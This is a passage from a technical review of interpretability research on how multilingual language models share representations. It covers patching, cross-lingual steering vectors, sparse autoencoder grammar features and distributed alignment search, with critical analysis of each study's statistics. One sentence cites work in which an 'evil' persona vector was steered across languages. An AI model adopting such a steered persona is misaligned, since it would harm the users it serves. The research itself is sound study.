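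The descriptions therefore kept their content when the language changed, as one would expect if the model adds a language offset to a shared code. But the edit did not change the image positions, so the model could also have read the objects from the image again, much as Gemma took its content from the source sentence after the switch to English.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to undo the shift in layers 29 to 39. A reverse shift with half the original coefficient never restored the original language, and one with the same coefficient restored it in 4 to 42% of answers. Doubling the coefficient restored Japanese in 70% of answers and Korean and Vietnamese in all answers, but the proportion of objects mentioned fell to 8%. Many of the Japanese answers and over half of the Vietnamese ones were degenerate text.

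They conclude that the late shift cannot recover information that the middle layers have lost or redirected. The English answers still described the objects, which suggests that the information was not lost. The late shift may instead have been strong enough to damage the model, which could be tested by applying it to a Japanese run without the earlier shift. The experiment also cannot show whether English is easier to reach than other languages, because the earlier shift always pointed towards English.

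### Attention heads shared between translation and other tasks

A model that translates through a shared space may not need mechanisms used only for translation. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that models encode the source sentence in a common feature space, which they also use for ordinary text, and generate the target sentence from it.

To find the attention heads responsible, they fixed a correct translation *r* and measured how much more probable the model found it after reading the right source sentence than after reading a different one:

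$$M = \log p(r \mid \text{right source}) - \log p(r \mid \text{wrong source})$$

They then estimated how much each head contributes to *M*. Patching every head separately would take too many runs, so they used a linear approximation, where *z* is the head's output:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})$$

The controls test whether a head responds to a correct translation or to any change in the source. In one control, the "translation" was a copy of the source in the same language. In two others, neither source matched *r*; the source and *r* were in the same language in one and in different languages in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the ten leading heads were 5.2 times as large for real translations as for mismatched sentences in different languages. The ratio was 4.3 in Aya 23 8B.

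The same attention heads had the largest effects for nearly all 56 ordered pairs of the eight languages, and each head's effect was almost always in the same direction. In Llama, these heads were in layers 13 and 14, where Qian and Scherrer located the English switch and the arrival of content.

Brinton and colleagues next disabled the ten heads that most favoured correct translations. Translation quality, measured by word overlap with a reference, fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. On multiple-choice exam questions in a single language, disabling the ten heads also reduced the model's preference for the right answer more than disabling random heads did.

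The evidence for monolingual grammar is weaker. Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Disabling the ten heads reduced this preference in all eight languages, by 0.092 on average in Llama, but disabling random heads reduced it by 0.069. In Aya, disabling random heads reduced the preference more than disabling the chosen ones did.

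Disabling the ten heads that most opposed correct translations had a clearer effect. It strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences in every language, by an average of 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, while disabling the random controls slightly weakened it. Translation and grammar therefore seem to share some heads, but mainly ones that hinder both.

Two other findings fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A formula that adds one score for the source language and one for the target explained 93% of the variation in Llama's translation quality and 88% in Aya's, so little of the variation depended on the specific pairing of languages. Training Llama on mostly Xhosa text, with no translations, improved its Xhosa-to-English translation almost as much as training on translated sentences did, but improved its English-to-Xhosa translation less than half as much.

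Languages can share a head without sharing a representation. The same head could carry a French code in one run and a Chinese code in the next, so finding it active in 56 translation directions would show only that the languages use the same head. Brinton and colleagues exchanged head outputs only between prompts in the same translation direction, so their patches do not distinguish a shared code from language-specific ones.

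*Separating Syntax from Language* took the attention head with the most influence on word order and replaced its output during English-to-French translation with its average output from translations into another language. Averages from Vietnamese, which puts the noun first like French, changed the prediction little. Averages from German, which puts the adjective first, shifted the prediction towards the adjective without making it more German. The later layers could therefore use a word-order signal from another language, although the effect was small, and it was less consistent in one of the three models.

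Yet the head's average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders. The word-order signal may be too small a part of the head's output to show up in a similarity score computed over the whole vector.

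## Steering text in one language with vectors from another

If a model represents meaning the same way in English and Spanish, a steering vector made from English words should change Spanish text about as much as one made from Spanish words. The hidden state for "good" minus the one for "bad" should point in nearly the same direction as "bueno" minus "malo", so adding either difference to the model's hidden states should make a Spanish text more positive. Steering also lets researchers test open-ended generation, whereas most of the patching experiments had one correct answer.

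Two studies ran this test and drew different conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that English vectors steer text in another language about as well as vectors from that language do, as they would expect if the space were language-agnostic. Schut and colleagues found that English vectors work better, and concluded that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. Wu and colleagues' results are very noisy, and Schut and colleagues' finding could have causes that have little to do with how the space is organised.

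### Sentiment steering in Spanish and Chinese

Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. To make the continuations more positive, they subtracted the model's layer 17 hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good", multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at the same layer while the model wrote. They reversed the subtraction to make the continuations more negative. They also made vectors from words in each text's own language, using "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish and "好" and "坏" for Chinese.

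A classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation, with higher scores for more positive text. Two other models measured perplexity (lower means more fluent) and relevance to the original text. The experiment used 10 random seeds. The table adds each shift from the unsteered score and an approximate standard error for that shift:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{unsteered}}^2 + s_{\text{steered}}^2}{10}}$$

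Here $s$ is the standard deviation over seeds. The formula treats the runs as independent, so the true errors could be smaller if the steered and unsteered runs shared seeds.

| Text | Vector | Push | Sentiment (SD) | Shift | SE | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | None | None | 0.143 (0.022) | | | 7.35 | 0.861 |
| Spanish | Spanish | Negative | 0.125 (0.034) | −0.018 | 0.013 | 10.54 | 0.842 |
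| Spanish | English | Negative | 0.139 (0.026) | −0.004 | 0.011 | 8.75 | 0.857 |
| Spanish | Spanish | Positive | 0.175 (0.035) | +0.032 | 0.013 | 7.98 | 0.856 |
| Spanish | English | Positive | 0.159 (0.026) | +0.016 | 0.011 | 7.35 | 0.859 |
| Chinese | None | None | 0.178 (0.030) | | | 11.06 | 0.869 |
| Chinese | Chinese | Negative | 0.152 (0.040) | −0.026 | 0.016 | 10.78 | 0.866 |
| Chinese | English | Negative | 0.161 (0.029) | −0.017 | 0.013 | 11.36 | 0.864 |
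| Chinese | Chinese | Positive | 0.153 (0.034) | −0.025 | 0.014 | 11.12 | 0.870 |
| Chinese | English | Positive | 0.179 (0.032) | +0.001 | 0.014 | 10.90 | 0.869 |

No shift is larger than the standard deviation of the steered runs. Only the shift from the Spanish positive vector on Spanish text is more than two standard errors from zero. The four shifts from English vectors are between 0.1 and 1.5 standard errors from zero.

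The Chinese positive vector made Chinese text more negative, by 1.7 standard errors. This may well be noise, but it is the only Llama 3 condition in which the English vector did better than the native one.

Comparing the positive and negative pushes with each other gives a stronger test. For English vectors, the gap between them is 0.020 in Spanish and 0.018 in Chinese, an average of 0.019 with a standard error of about 0.009. So English vectors probably have some effect in Llama 3. The data are too noisy to show that English vectors work as well as native ones, because the data would also fit English vectors with half the effect of native ones.

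The effects in Llama 2 were larger but less consistent. English negative vectors lowered the sentiment of Spanish text by 0.047 (about 5 standard errors) and of Chinese text by 0.067 (2.5 standard errors). English positive vectors raised sentiment by only 0.005 in Spanish and 0.004 in Chinese, both within one standard error. Native Chinese vectors shifted sentiment by −0.106 (negative) and +0.136 (positive), but the positive one also raised average perplexity from 15 to 546, with a standard deviation of 1,544, so one or two runs probably produced incoherent text. Native Spanish vectors shifted sentiment by −0.001 and +0.020.

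In Llama 2, the English vector and the native-language vectors do not seem equally effective. On Chinese text, the Chinese vector raised sentiment far more than the English one did, while on Spanish text, the English vector lowered it far more than the Spanish one did. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the Llama 2 results as very similar to those for Llama 3.

The experiment also had no random-vector control. If any disturbance makes Llama 2 write more negatively, English negative vectors would seem to work and English positive vectors would seem to fail, as happened here.

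### English words in code, images and sounds

Wu and colleagues believe models use the same hub for other kinds of data, and tested this by editing hidden states with vectors for English words. Python's "range" function accepts either one argument, the end of the range, or two, the start and the end. In 159 calls with one argument, the researchers added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" to the hidden state at the opening bracket. At the best strength, Llama 2 switched to the two-argument form in 67% of cases.

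A similar edit worked on sums such as "4=1+3". Pushing the hidden state from "three" towards "two" made the model write "2" and then add "+1", which kept the sum correct. This happened in over 90% of 846 sums at the best edit strength. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the edit changed the model's reasoning, but an edit that changed only the one digit would have the same result, because "4=1+2" needs "+1" to be correct.

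For images, the researchers used Chameleon, a model that takes both pictures and text as input. They gave it a picture with a red part and a green part, overwrote the hidden states of the red part with the output vector for "blue" minus the one for "red", and asked which two colours the picture contained. Because inserting "blue" might make the model more likely to answer "blue" about anything, they counted a trial as successful only if the model named both blue and green. They reasoned that a general bias would also make the answer for the unedited colour wrong. The success rate exceeded 80% at the best layers, across 48 colour combinations.

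The control rules out a bias towards "blue" strong enough to override the green, but it may miss a weaker one. The edit also removes red from the picture, so a model that could still detect green and had a slight bias might give the same answer. Asking where the blue was would be a better test, but Chameleon could not answer questions about position even without an edit.

The researchers asked SALMONN, a model that processes sound, whether the animal in a recording was a mammal, so the model had to use the inserted animal name rather than just repeat it. The average probability of "yes" moved in the intended direction, but it stayed above one half even when the researchers pushed mammal sounds towards non-mammals.

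These experiments are decent evidence that later layers can use the vectors of English words at positions that normally hold code, images or sound. Wu and colleagues didn't try words from other languages, so the experiments don't show whether English has a special role.

### English vectors in four larger models

Schut and colleagues steered models towards particular words. They built a dataset, LLM-Insight, with 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each word has ten sentences that contain it and ten prompts that could continue with it or with other words, such as "They adopted a", which could lead to "animal" or "daughter". GPT-4o wrote the sentences and prompts, and native speakers corrected them.

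Each topic vector was the hidden states for one set of sentences minus those for a contrasting set, such as sentences with "good" minus sentences with "bad". For words without a natural opposite, the subtracted set was a general comparison set. Another vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and the model didn't stutter or produce incoherent text.

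The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Aya 23 35B and Mixtral 8x22B. English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Schut and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether words appear in English before the model writes them in another language. They had each model generate 720 sentences, and GPT-4o judged whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, the most multilingual of the four.

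The rate depended on the part of speech. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did. When Llama wrote about a boat in French, "lake" came before "lac", but no English word came before "du". This suggests that the English-centred hypothesis applies mainly to words that carry the meaning of a sentence.

However, the lens favours English here because it reads one token at a time, and English words tend to have fewer tokens. Mixtral splits the Mandarin target words into 3.5 tokens on average and the English ones into 1.3. None of the Mandarin words is a single token, so the lens could show "water" in full but not its Mandarin equivalent.

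In another experiment, the researchers mixed the hidden states of two prompts that ask for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in English and Dutch:

$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

As with the averaged donors for BOOK, the mixture keeps OTTAWA in full if the concept and language parts add. Accuracy usually fell between the accuracies for the two languages, as this predicts. But separate codes for each language could also survive the mixing, because both vectors lead to the same city and many capitals are spelled the same in English and Dutch.

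The models answered the mixed prompts in English more often than in any other language. Schut and colleagues see this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but it could just reflect the tendency Qian and Scherrer found for models to default to English regardless of content.

### Two readings of the steering results

Both studies treat equal effects from English and target-language vectors as the sign of a shared space, but only Wu and colleagues believe they found them. Schut and colleagues nevertheless count Wu's results as support for their own, because they think the results show English vectors working as well as target-language vectors or slightly better. The tables don't really show this, since the target-language vector had the larger effect in the intended direction in three of four comparisons for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.

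The two positions also overlap. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that a model's dominant language "anchors" the shared space, so they too expect hidden states to lie near English words in a model trained mostly on English. Only Schut and colleagues make the stronger claim that models select content words in English and then translate them.

Schut and colleagues suggest that studies in the literature may disagree because their tasks differ, since word translation has one correct answer and free writing has many. That might explain why they disagree with Dumas and colleagues, but not why they disagree with Wu and colleagues, who also used free continuations. The Schut and Wu studies measured different things, though, and an overall shift in tone is much less specific than a particular word.

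### Other reasons why English vectors might win

An English advantage is possible even if all languages share exactly the same code. Suppose that the vector for a topic in language $L$ is

$$v_L = g_L s + r_L$$

where $s$ is a direction of length one that all languages share, $g_L$ is how far the vector extends along it, and $r_L$ is everything else, including language-specific information and noise. Adding $\alpha v_L$ moves the hidden state by $\alpha g_L$ in the shared direction. English vectors could therefore work better because they are longer, which makes $g_L$ larger, or because they are cleaner, which makes $r_L$ smaller. Neither would mean that the model chooses its words in English.

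Schut and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. If the leftover parts $r_L$ are equally large and unrelated, 80% of each vector's squared length lies in the shared direction. The remaining 20% would be noise and language-specific information, which is enough to produce differences in steering. Averaging vectors from five languages would raise the shared part to about 95%.

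The design allows several such explanations. The researchers used five held-out words to choose one strength for all topic vectors, so longer vectors changed the hidden states more. English words had the fewest tokens in every model, which may have made their meaning easier to extract. The researchers also tried topic vectors only at every fifth layer. English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer, but the researchers could have missed the best layer for a native vector that works only in a narrow range of layers.

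| Possible cause of the English advantage | Control | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| English vectors are longer | Give all vectors the same length, or compare them over a range of strengths | The advantage disappears |
| English vectors are cleaner | Use more sentences for other languages, or average several languages | Native or averaged vectors catch up |
| The model has learned English words better | Compare words that it knows equally well and that are single tokens in both languages | The advantage shrinks |
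| Other vectors work at fewer layers | Test every layer and choose the best on held-out words | The advantage shrinks |
| The model chooses words in its dominant language | Apply all these controls, then repeat the test in a model trained mostly on Chinese | The advantage survives the controls and passes to Chinese vectors |

The last control is not enough without the others, because a model trained mostly on Chinese would also have learned Chinese words better. Chinese vectors might therefore work best in that model even if its latent space were not centred on any language.

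### Vector length

The length of a steering vector matters in practice. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, made sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they compared a vector made from English words with one made from the pooled words of 11 languages. The English vector was longer in all three models. At high strengths it often turned text in other languages into gibberish, while the pooled vector was generally more stable.

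The result of a comparison at one fixed strength could therefore depend on the strength chosen. A longer English vector will look better at a low strength and worse at one high enough to make the text incoherent.

With each vector at its best settings, the differences were small. The English vector succeeded about 1 percentage point more often in the four languages with the most training data. The pooled vector did 1.4 to 2.5 points better in Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque. For Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, the pooled vector did clearly better only in Gemma 3.

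Laurent and colleagues then checked how much of the difference came from the vectors' lengths. In Gemma 3, the pooled vector steered Hausa text successfully 58.9% of the time and the English vector 54.6%. When they rescaled the English vector to the pooled vector's length and used the same strength, it reached 56.1%, or 56.5% when they also applied it to the same layers and neurons. Length and strength account for just over a third of the gap. The remaining gap was statistically significant for sentiment but not for the full success rate, which also required the text to be in the right language.

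The study can't show whether English vectors work better than native ones, because it included no vector built from Hausa alone, or from any other single language except English. The pooled vector also contained words from the language being tested. The word lists were machine-translated from an English list, so they reflected English judgements of what is positive.

### Vectors of equal length from six languages

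In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed the length problem by giving every vector the same length. They steered four models towards metaphor, idiom, irony or sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each vector was the average hidden state for figurative examples minus the average for literal image captions. Across 408 combinations, a vector from another language raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. In separate tests, random vectors mostly left the rate near its unsteered level.

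In three of the four models, vectors from other languages did better on average than English vectors, even on English text (26.0% against 21.9% in Qwen3-8B). This counts against the idea that English codes always work best, though the quality of the figurative examples may also have differed between languages.

The researchers then split each native vector into two parts. They averaged the vectors from all the other languages, removed that direction from the native vector, and scaled the remainder back to full length. The average matched or beat the native vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. The remainder did worse than the native vector in all 24.

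A mostly shared direction with some noise would produce this result, which is better evidence for sharing than either earlier study provides. The exception is Bengali, whose native vectors beat the average of the others in every model (20.6% to 14.4% in Ministral), so some useful information was probably specific to Bengali. The leftover part also did better than no steering in 52 of 88 more detailed comparisons.

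The meaning of the shared direction is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that averages built from the other figures of speech also increased the intended one, so part of the direction may represent something like "less like an image caption". The captions can't be the whole explanation, because average effects were also positive with other literal examples.

Their results also show that a language can be a good source of vectors but a poor target for them. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6. German vectors raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while vectors from other languages raised it in German by 19.4. The source averages are not quite comparable, because each excludes the language's own text and German text was easier to steer than Bengali text.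 This could account for only about 4 of the 12 points between the two source averages.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites work by Kim and Kang in which vectors for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. The high-resource vectors may have been better, or the low-resource languages may have been easier to steer. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing vectors from several source languages on the same target language.

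Similar vectors do not necessarily have similar effects. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for classifying emotions point in very similar directions whether they come from English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. But Punglia and colleagues found that a language direction's prominence in the hidden states does not predict how much it changes behaviour.

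Transfer may also depend on the kind of concept. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) estimated directions for visual concepts in a vision-language model with an English prompt, then used them to steer the model's answers to questions in English and Chinese. With 16 examples per concept, steering towards a colour succeeded 83.5% of the time in English and 83.0% in Chinese, and steering towards materials and activities succeeded more often in Chinese than in English. For people's names, the success rate fell from 43.8% in English to 11.7% in Chinese. The direction for a name may encode much of its English spelling, or the model may not have learned the name in Chinese.

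## Grammatical features and subspaces that work across languages

Sentiment steering is hard to score because a text can always be slightly more or less positive. Grammar gives a clearer test because a Spanish verb is either singular or plural, and the subject determines which is right. If a model represents plural subjects the same way in English and Spanish, editing its hidden states along a direction found in English sentences should change Spanish "era" (was) to "eran" (were).

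In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) tried this on Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model. They paired English prompts such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which continues with "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", which continues with "have". Patching between paired prompts showed that the subject's number reaches the last token at layer 13, mainly through one attention head. The direction along which that head's outputs vary most separates singular subjects from plural ones.

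They computed this direction from 50 English examples, scaled it to the length of the head's output, and added it to that output in Spanish prompts such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" (the engineer who helped the singer). The model then preferred plural verbs after singular subjects. Subtracting the direction made it prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same.

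The components that read the signal are partly shared too. One neuron in layer 13 promotes plural verb forms when its value is positive and singular forms when it is negative, for both the English and the Spanish verbs tested. Another neuron, in the last layer, responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as French "ont" and Italian "abbiano". This fits the three-stage picture, in which late components turn a shared number signal into the words of particular languages.

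The study covered one model and two languages that mark number similarly. It had no random-direction control, although a random edit would be unlikely to change the verb's number without affecting the other predictions.

### Finding shared features with a sparse autoencoder

Ferrando and Costa-jussà knew which property they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from hidden states without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. It writes a hidden state as

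$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + \epsilon(h)$$

Each feature $v_i$ is a unit vector. The number $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the dictionary does not capture. Training makes $\epsilon(h)$ small while penalising the total activity $\sum_i f_i(h)$, so only a few features are active at a time. This is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable property.

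In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions.

To find the features for a grammatical property such as past tense, they first trained a simple classifier in each of up to 23 languages to detect the property from the hidden states. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score and kept the top 32 for each language and property. A feature counted as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages.

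For some properties, up to half of the top features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama 3, trained mostly on English, showed about as much overlap as the multilingual Aya.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the classifiers again. For Llama 3, removing all the multilingual features lowered their average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

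These figures are for classifiers that the researchers trained, so they don't directly show whether Llama 3 itself would make more grammatical mistakes. Some of the drop is also expected, because the researchers chose the features for their influence on these same classifiers. The result does show that a small set of widely shared features carries most of the information that the classifiers use. The model's higher layers might use other information. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the text that the model wrote.

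The method may overstate sharing for two further reasons. The threshold of "at least two languages" is easy to meet when the list includes languages as similar as Spanish and Portuguese. The dictionaries were also trained on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they are unlikely to include a feature that only Turkish needs. Such a feature would end up in the error term, where the method cannot find it. The Llama 3 dictionary's reconstructions do preserve the model's predictions less well in some other languages. They scored 0.93 for English and French but 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese, where 1 means that replacing hidden states with their reconstructions does no harm to the predictions.

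### Changing the grammar of a translation

A second experiment did test the model's output. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set one multilingual feature *k* to a chosen value *c*:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f_k(h))\,v_k$$

This is steering along $v_k$, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. They made the edit at the last token each time the model generated a new token. To score the edit, they gave the finished translation to the unedited model and checked whether the classifier's label had changed, for example from present to past.

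Editing a single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it seldom changed the other properties, but for some properties the edit often failed. Brinkmann and colleagues picked the features by hand and had to tune *c* for each property and language. The values that worked were usually far higher than any the feature reaches in ordinary text, and some edits produced nonsense.

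This is better evidence for sharing than the ablation, since the same feature altered grammar in text that the model wrote in different languages. It shows that the later layers can respond to the feature in each language, but the values were so extreme that it is less clear whether they do so in normal use. Brinton and colleagues, including Brinkmann, say that these findings do not in themselves confirm that models translate through a common space.

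By contrast, sparse features failed to switch the output language in Gemma, perhaps because capturing the choice of English takes more features than capturing tense or number.

### Learning a direction from its effect

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden states, so none of its features is guaranteed to control the output. Distributed alignment search instead trains a direction to change the output as intended.

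Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method because properties need not line up with individual neurons. They give the example of a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. It has two neurons:

$$n_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad n_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

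The network answers "true" if $n_1 + n_2$ exceeds 1.8. If the recipient's inputs are 0 and 1 and the donor's are 1 and 1, giving the recipient the donor's first input should change the answer to "true". But copying the value of the donor's first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we rotate the pair of values back by 20°, the first coordinate is the first input, and copying that coordinate changes the answer to "true".

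Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent. In the one-dimensional version it learns a single direction *a* of length one, and the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + (a^\top h_D - a^\top h)\,a$$

This is the subspace swap from earlier with only one direction. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts *a* to make the donor's answer $y_D$ as probable as possible after the edit:

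$$\min_a \; -\sum \log p_{\text{edited}}(y_D)$$

Training on the output makes the method powerful, and a little too powerful. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared it with other ways of finding directions on 29 English grammar tasks. They scored each edit by how far it moved the odds from the recipient's answer $y_R$ towards the donor's:

$$\text{odds} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_R)}{p(y_D)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(y_D)}{p_{\text{edited}}(y_R)}\right)$$

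A score of 0 means the edit had no effect. If the model favours "is" over "are" by nine to one and the edit reverses those odds, the score is log 81, or about 4.4.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, distributed alignment search had an average score of 9.95, while directions from a linear classifier averaged 3.42. Arora and colleagues then repeated the training with meaningless answers, such as "dog" for singular and "give" for plural. Distributed alignment search scored only 2.48 higher on the real answers than on the meaningless ones, while the classifier directions scored 3.79 higher. Distributed alignment search also found effective directions in an untrained model. A high score on the training task is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

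### One direction tested in fifteen languages

Transfer to another language is a harder test, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only changes "is" to "are" would work on Bulgarian verbs. Boguraev and colleagues built their study around this test. They learned a separate direction for each combination of language, construction, layer and position in the sentence, from at most 400 examples. They then measured each direction's effect on 100 new sentence pairs in every other language that has the construction.

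| Construction | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | "The man near the cabinet" continues with "is", "The men near the cabinet" with "are" |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | "James lied because" continues with "he", "Mary lied because" with "she" |
| Filler-gap | 7 | "I know that she saw" continues with "the", "I know what she saw" with a full stop |

In the filler-gap sentences, "what" is already the object of "saw", so the model should predict that the sentence will end. The languages were mostly European, with Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean for some constructions. The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, which are explicitly multilingual, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

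Boguraev and colleagues used the same odds score and took the highest value across layers at each position. For many comparisons, they divided that value by the direction's score in its own language.

The study used three controls. The random-label control keeps the same sentences but measures whether the edit also shifts the odds between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give". The other-phenomenon control tests a direction on a different construction, such as a number direction on pronouns. A good direction should have no effect in either of these controls. The new-label control uses different words that follow the same rule, such as "has" and "have" for a direction trained on "is" and "are", and a good direction should shift the odds between them.

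Directions from other languages scored significantly higher than the random-label and other-phenomenon controls for every construction, model and position. The other results were less consistent. Each fraction in the table is out of 12 tests, one for each combination of four models and three positions.

| | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer significantly better within a language family | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
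| Transfer to new labels significantly above random labels | 12 of 12 | Not tested | 4 of 12 |
| Change in score per standard deviation of grammatical distance | −0.43 to −0.58 | −0.32 to −0.50 | −0.54 to −1.04 |

The random-label control used by Boguraev and colleagues is easier to pass than it sounds, because they only tested their directions on words such as "dog" and "give". A direction trained to make "are" more likely would rarely make "give" more likely as well. Arora and colleagues trained directions on such words, which measures how readily the method can force an arbitrary answer. The transfer from French to German is a better safeguard against forced answers, since the French direction was trained without any German answers.

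The new-label test gives strong results for number agreement and weak results for filler-gap sentences. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the weak results to the smaller number of languages and to very high scores within each language, which make the normalised transfer look small. They could not run the test for gender because no other pair of pronouns works across the languages.

### Partial sharing

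The last row of the table comes from a regression of the transfer score on the distance between two languages' grammars, measured using a database of syntactic properties. Greater distance was associated with less transfer at every position. The score is a logarithm, so a drop of 0.32 to 1.04 means the edit's effect on the odds was 27 to 65% smaller.

The results point to partial sharing, in which each language has its own direction for a grammatical property, and these directions overlap more when the languages have similar grammar. Two simpler hypotheses don't fit the results. If the code for PLURAL were fully language-agnostic, a Spanish direction should work as well in Bulgarian as in Italian, after allowing for some languages being easier to edit than others. If each language had its own separate code, the Spanish direction should fail in both.

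A simple model shows how overlap would turn into graded transfer. Suppose Italian represents number along a direction $d$, later layers read it along the same direction, and everything after the edit is linear. Swapping values along a Spanish direction $a$ picks up only the part of the Italian difference that lies along $a$, and the later layers register only the part of the change that lies along $d$. With an angle θ between the two directions,

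$$\frac{\text{effect of the Spanish direction in Italian}}{\text{effect of the Italian direction in Italian}} = \cos^2\theta$$

Directions with a cosine of 0.9 would give 81% of the full effect, those with a cosine of 0.5 would give 25%, and perpendicular directions would give none.

The formula also gives full transfer when the two languages' directions are opposite, with a cosine of −1. The donor and recipient sentences are both in the tested language, and only the direction comes from another language, so the swap would still work if plural subjects in Italian lay where singular ones do in Spanish. Successful transfer therefore shows that two languages represent number along the same line, but not that the same end is plural in both. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's edit does test this for English and Spanish, because adding the English vector had to push Spanish verbs towards the plural.

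The size of the distance effect is less certain than its sign. Boguraev and colleagues' transfer scores include each direction's score in its own language, where the distance is zero. If those scores went into the regression, they would steepen the slope even if each direction worked equally well in all other languages. This might explain why filler-gap sentences, which have the highest scores within a language, show the largest distance effect but no advantage for related languages.

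Other evidence, however, suggests that sharing between languages is a matter of degree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, located the units in language models that respond most to subject-verb agreement. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar structure shared more of these units. Like shared attention heads, shared units are weaker evidence than a direction that transfers between languages.

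It is also unclear whether grammatical similarity itself helps directions transfer between languages. Boguraev and colleagues found that grammatically similar languages also tend to have more related words and shared tokens, and they had too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens cannot be the whole cause, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

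The amount of training text seems to matter less, at least for two of the constructions. In mGPT, the correlation between a language's share of the training text and how well its directions worked in other languages was 0.18 for number agreement, 0.36 for filler-gap sentences and 0.63 for gender. Languages whose grammar is close to that of many others tended to supply good directions and respond well to foreign ones. These correlations are based on 7 to 13 languages. They also provide little evidence about an English-centred space, since mGPT was trained on 61 languages and the analysis left out the two Llama models because their training data is not public.

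Graded transfer might partly reflect differences between the grammars. Boguraev and colleagues point out that Arabic, which was not in the study, has a dual form for exactly two things, so an English singular-plural direction might work poorly in Arabic even if the model shares as much between the two languages as their grammars allow. *The Same But Different* (2024) similarly reports that models of English and Chinese used the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have, and extra components for word endings that only English uses.

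That study also found the same circuit in English and Chinese models trained separately, which cannot share any representation. Similar circuits can therefore arise just because two languages involve the same problem. Moving a direction from one language to another within a single model tests whether both languages use the same part of the hidden state, so it avoids this objection.

### Grammar or translated words

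Boguraev and colleagues use sentences that are close translations of one another, such as "The man near the cabinet" in English and "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" in Italian. They acknowledge that a direction might therefore transfer because the model aligns "men" with "uomini" and "are" with "sono", without any general representation of number.

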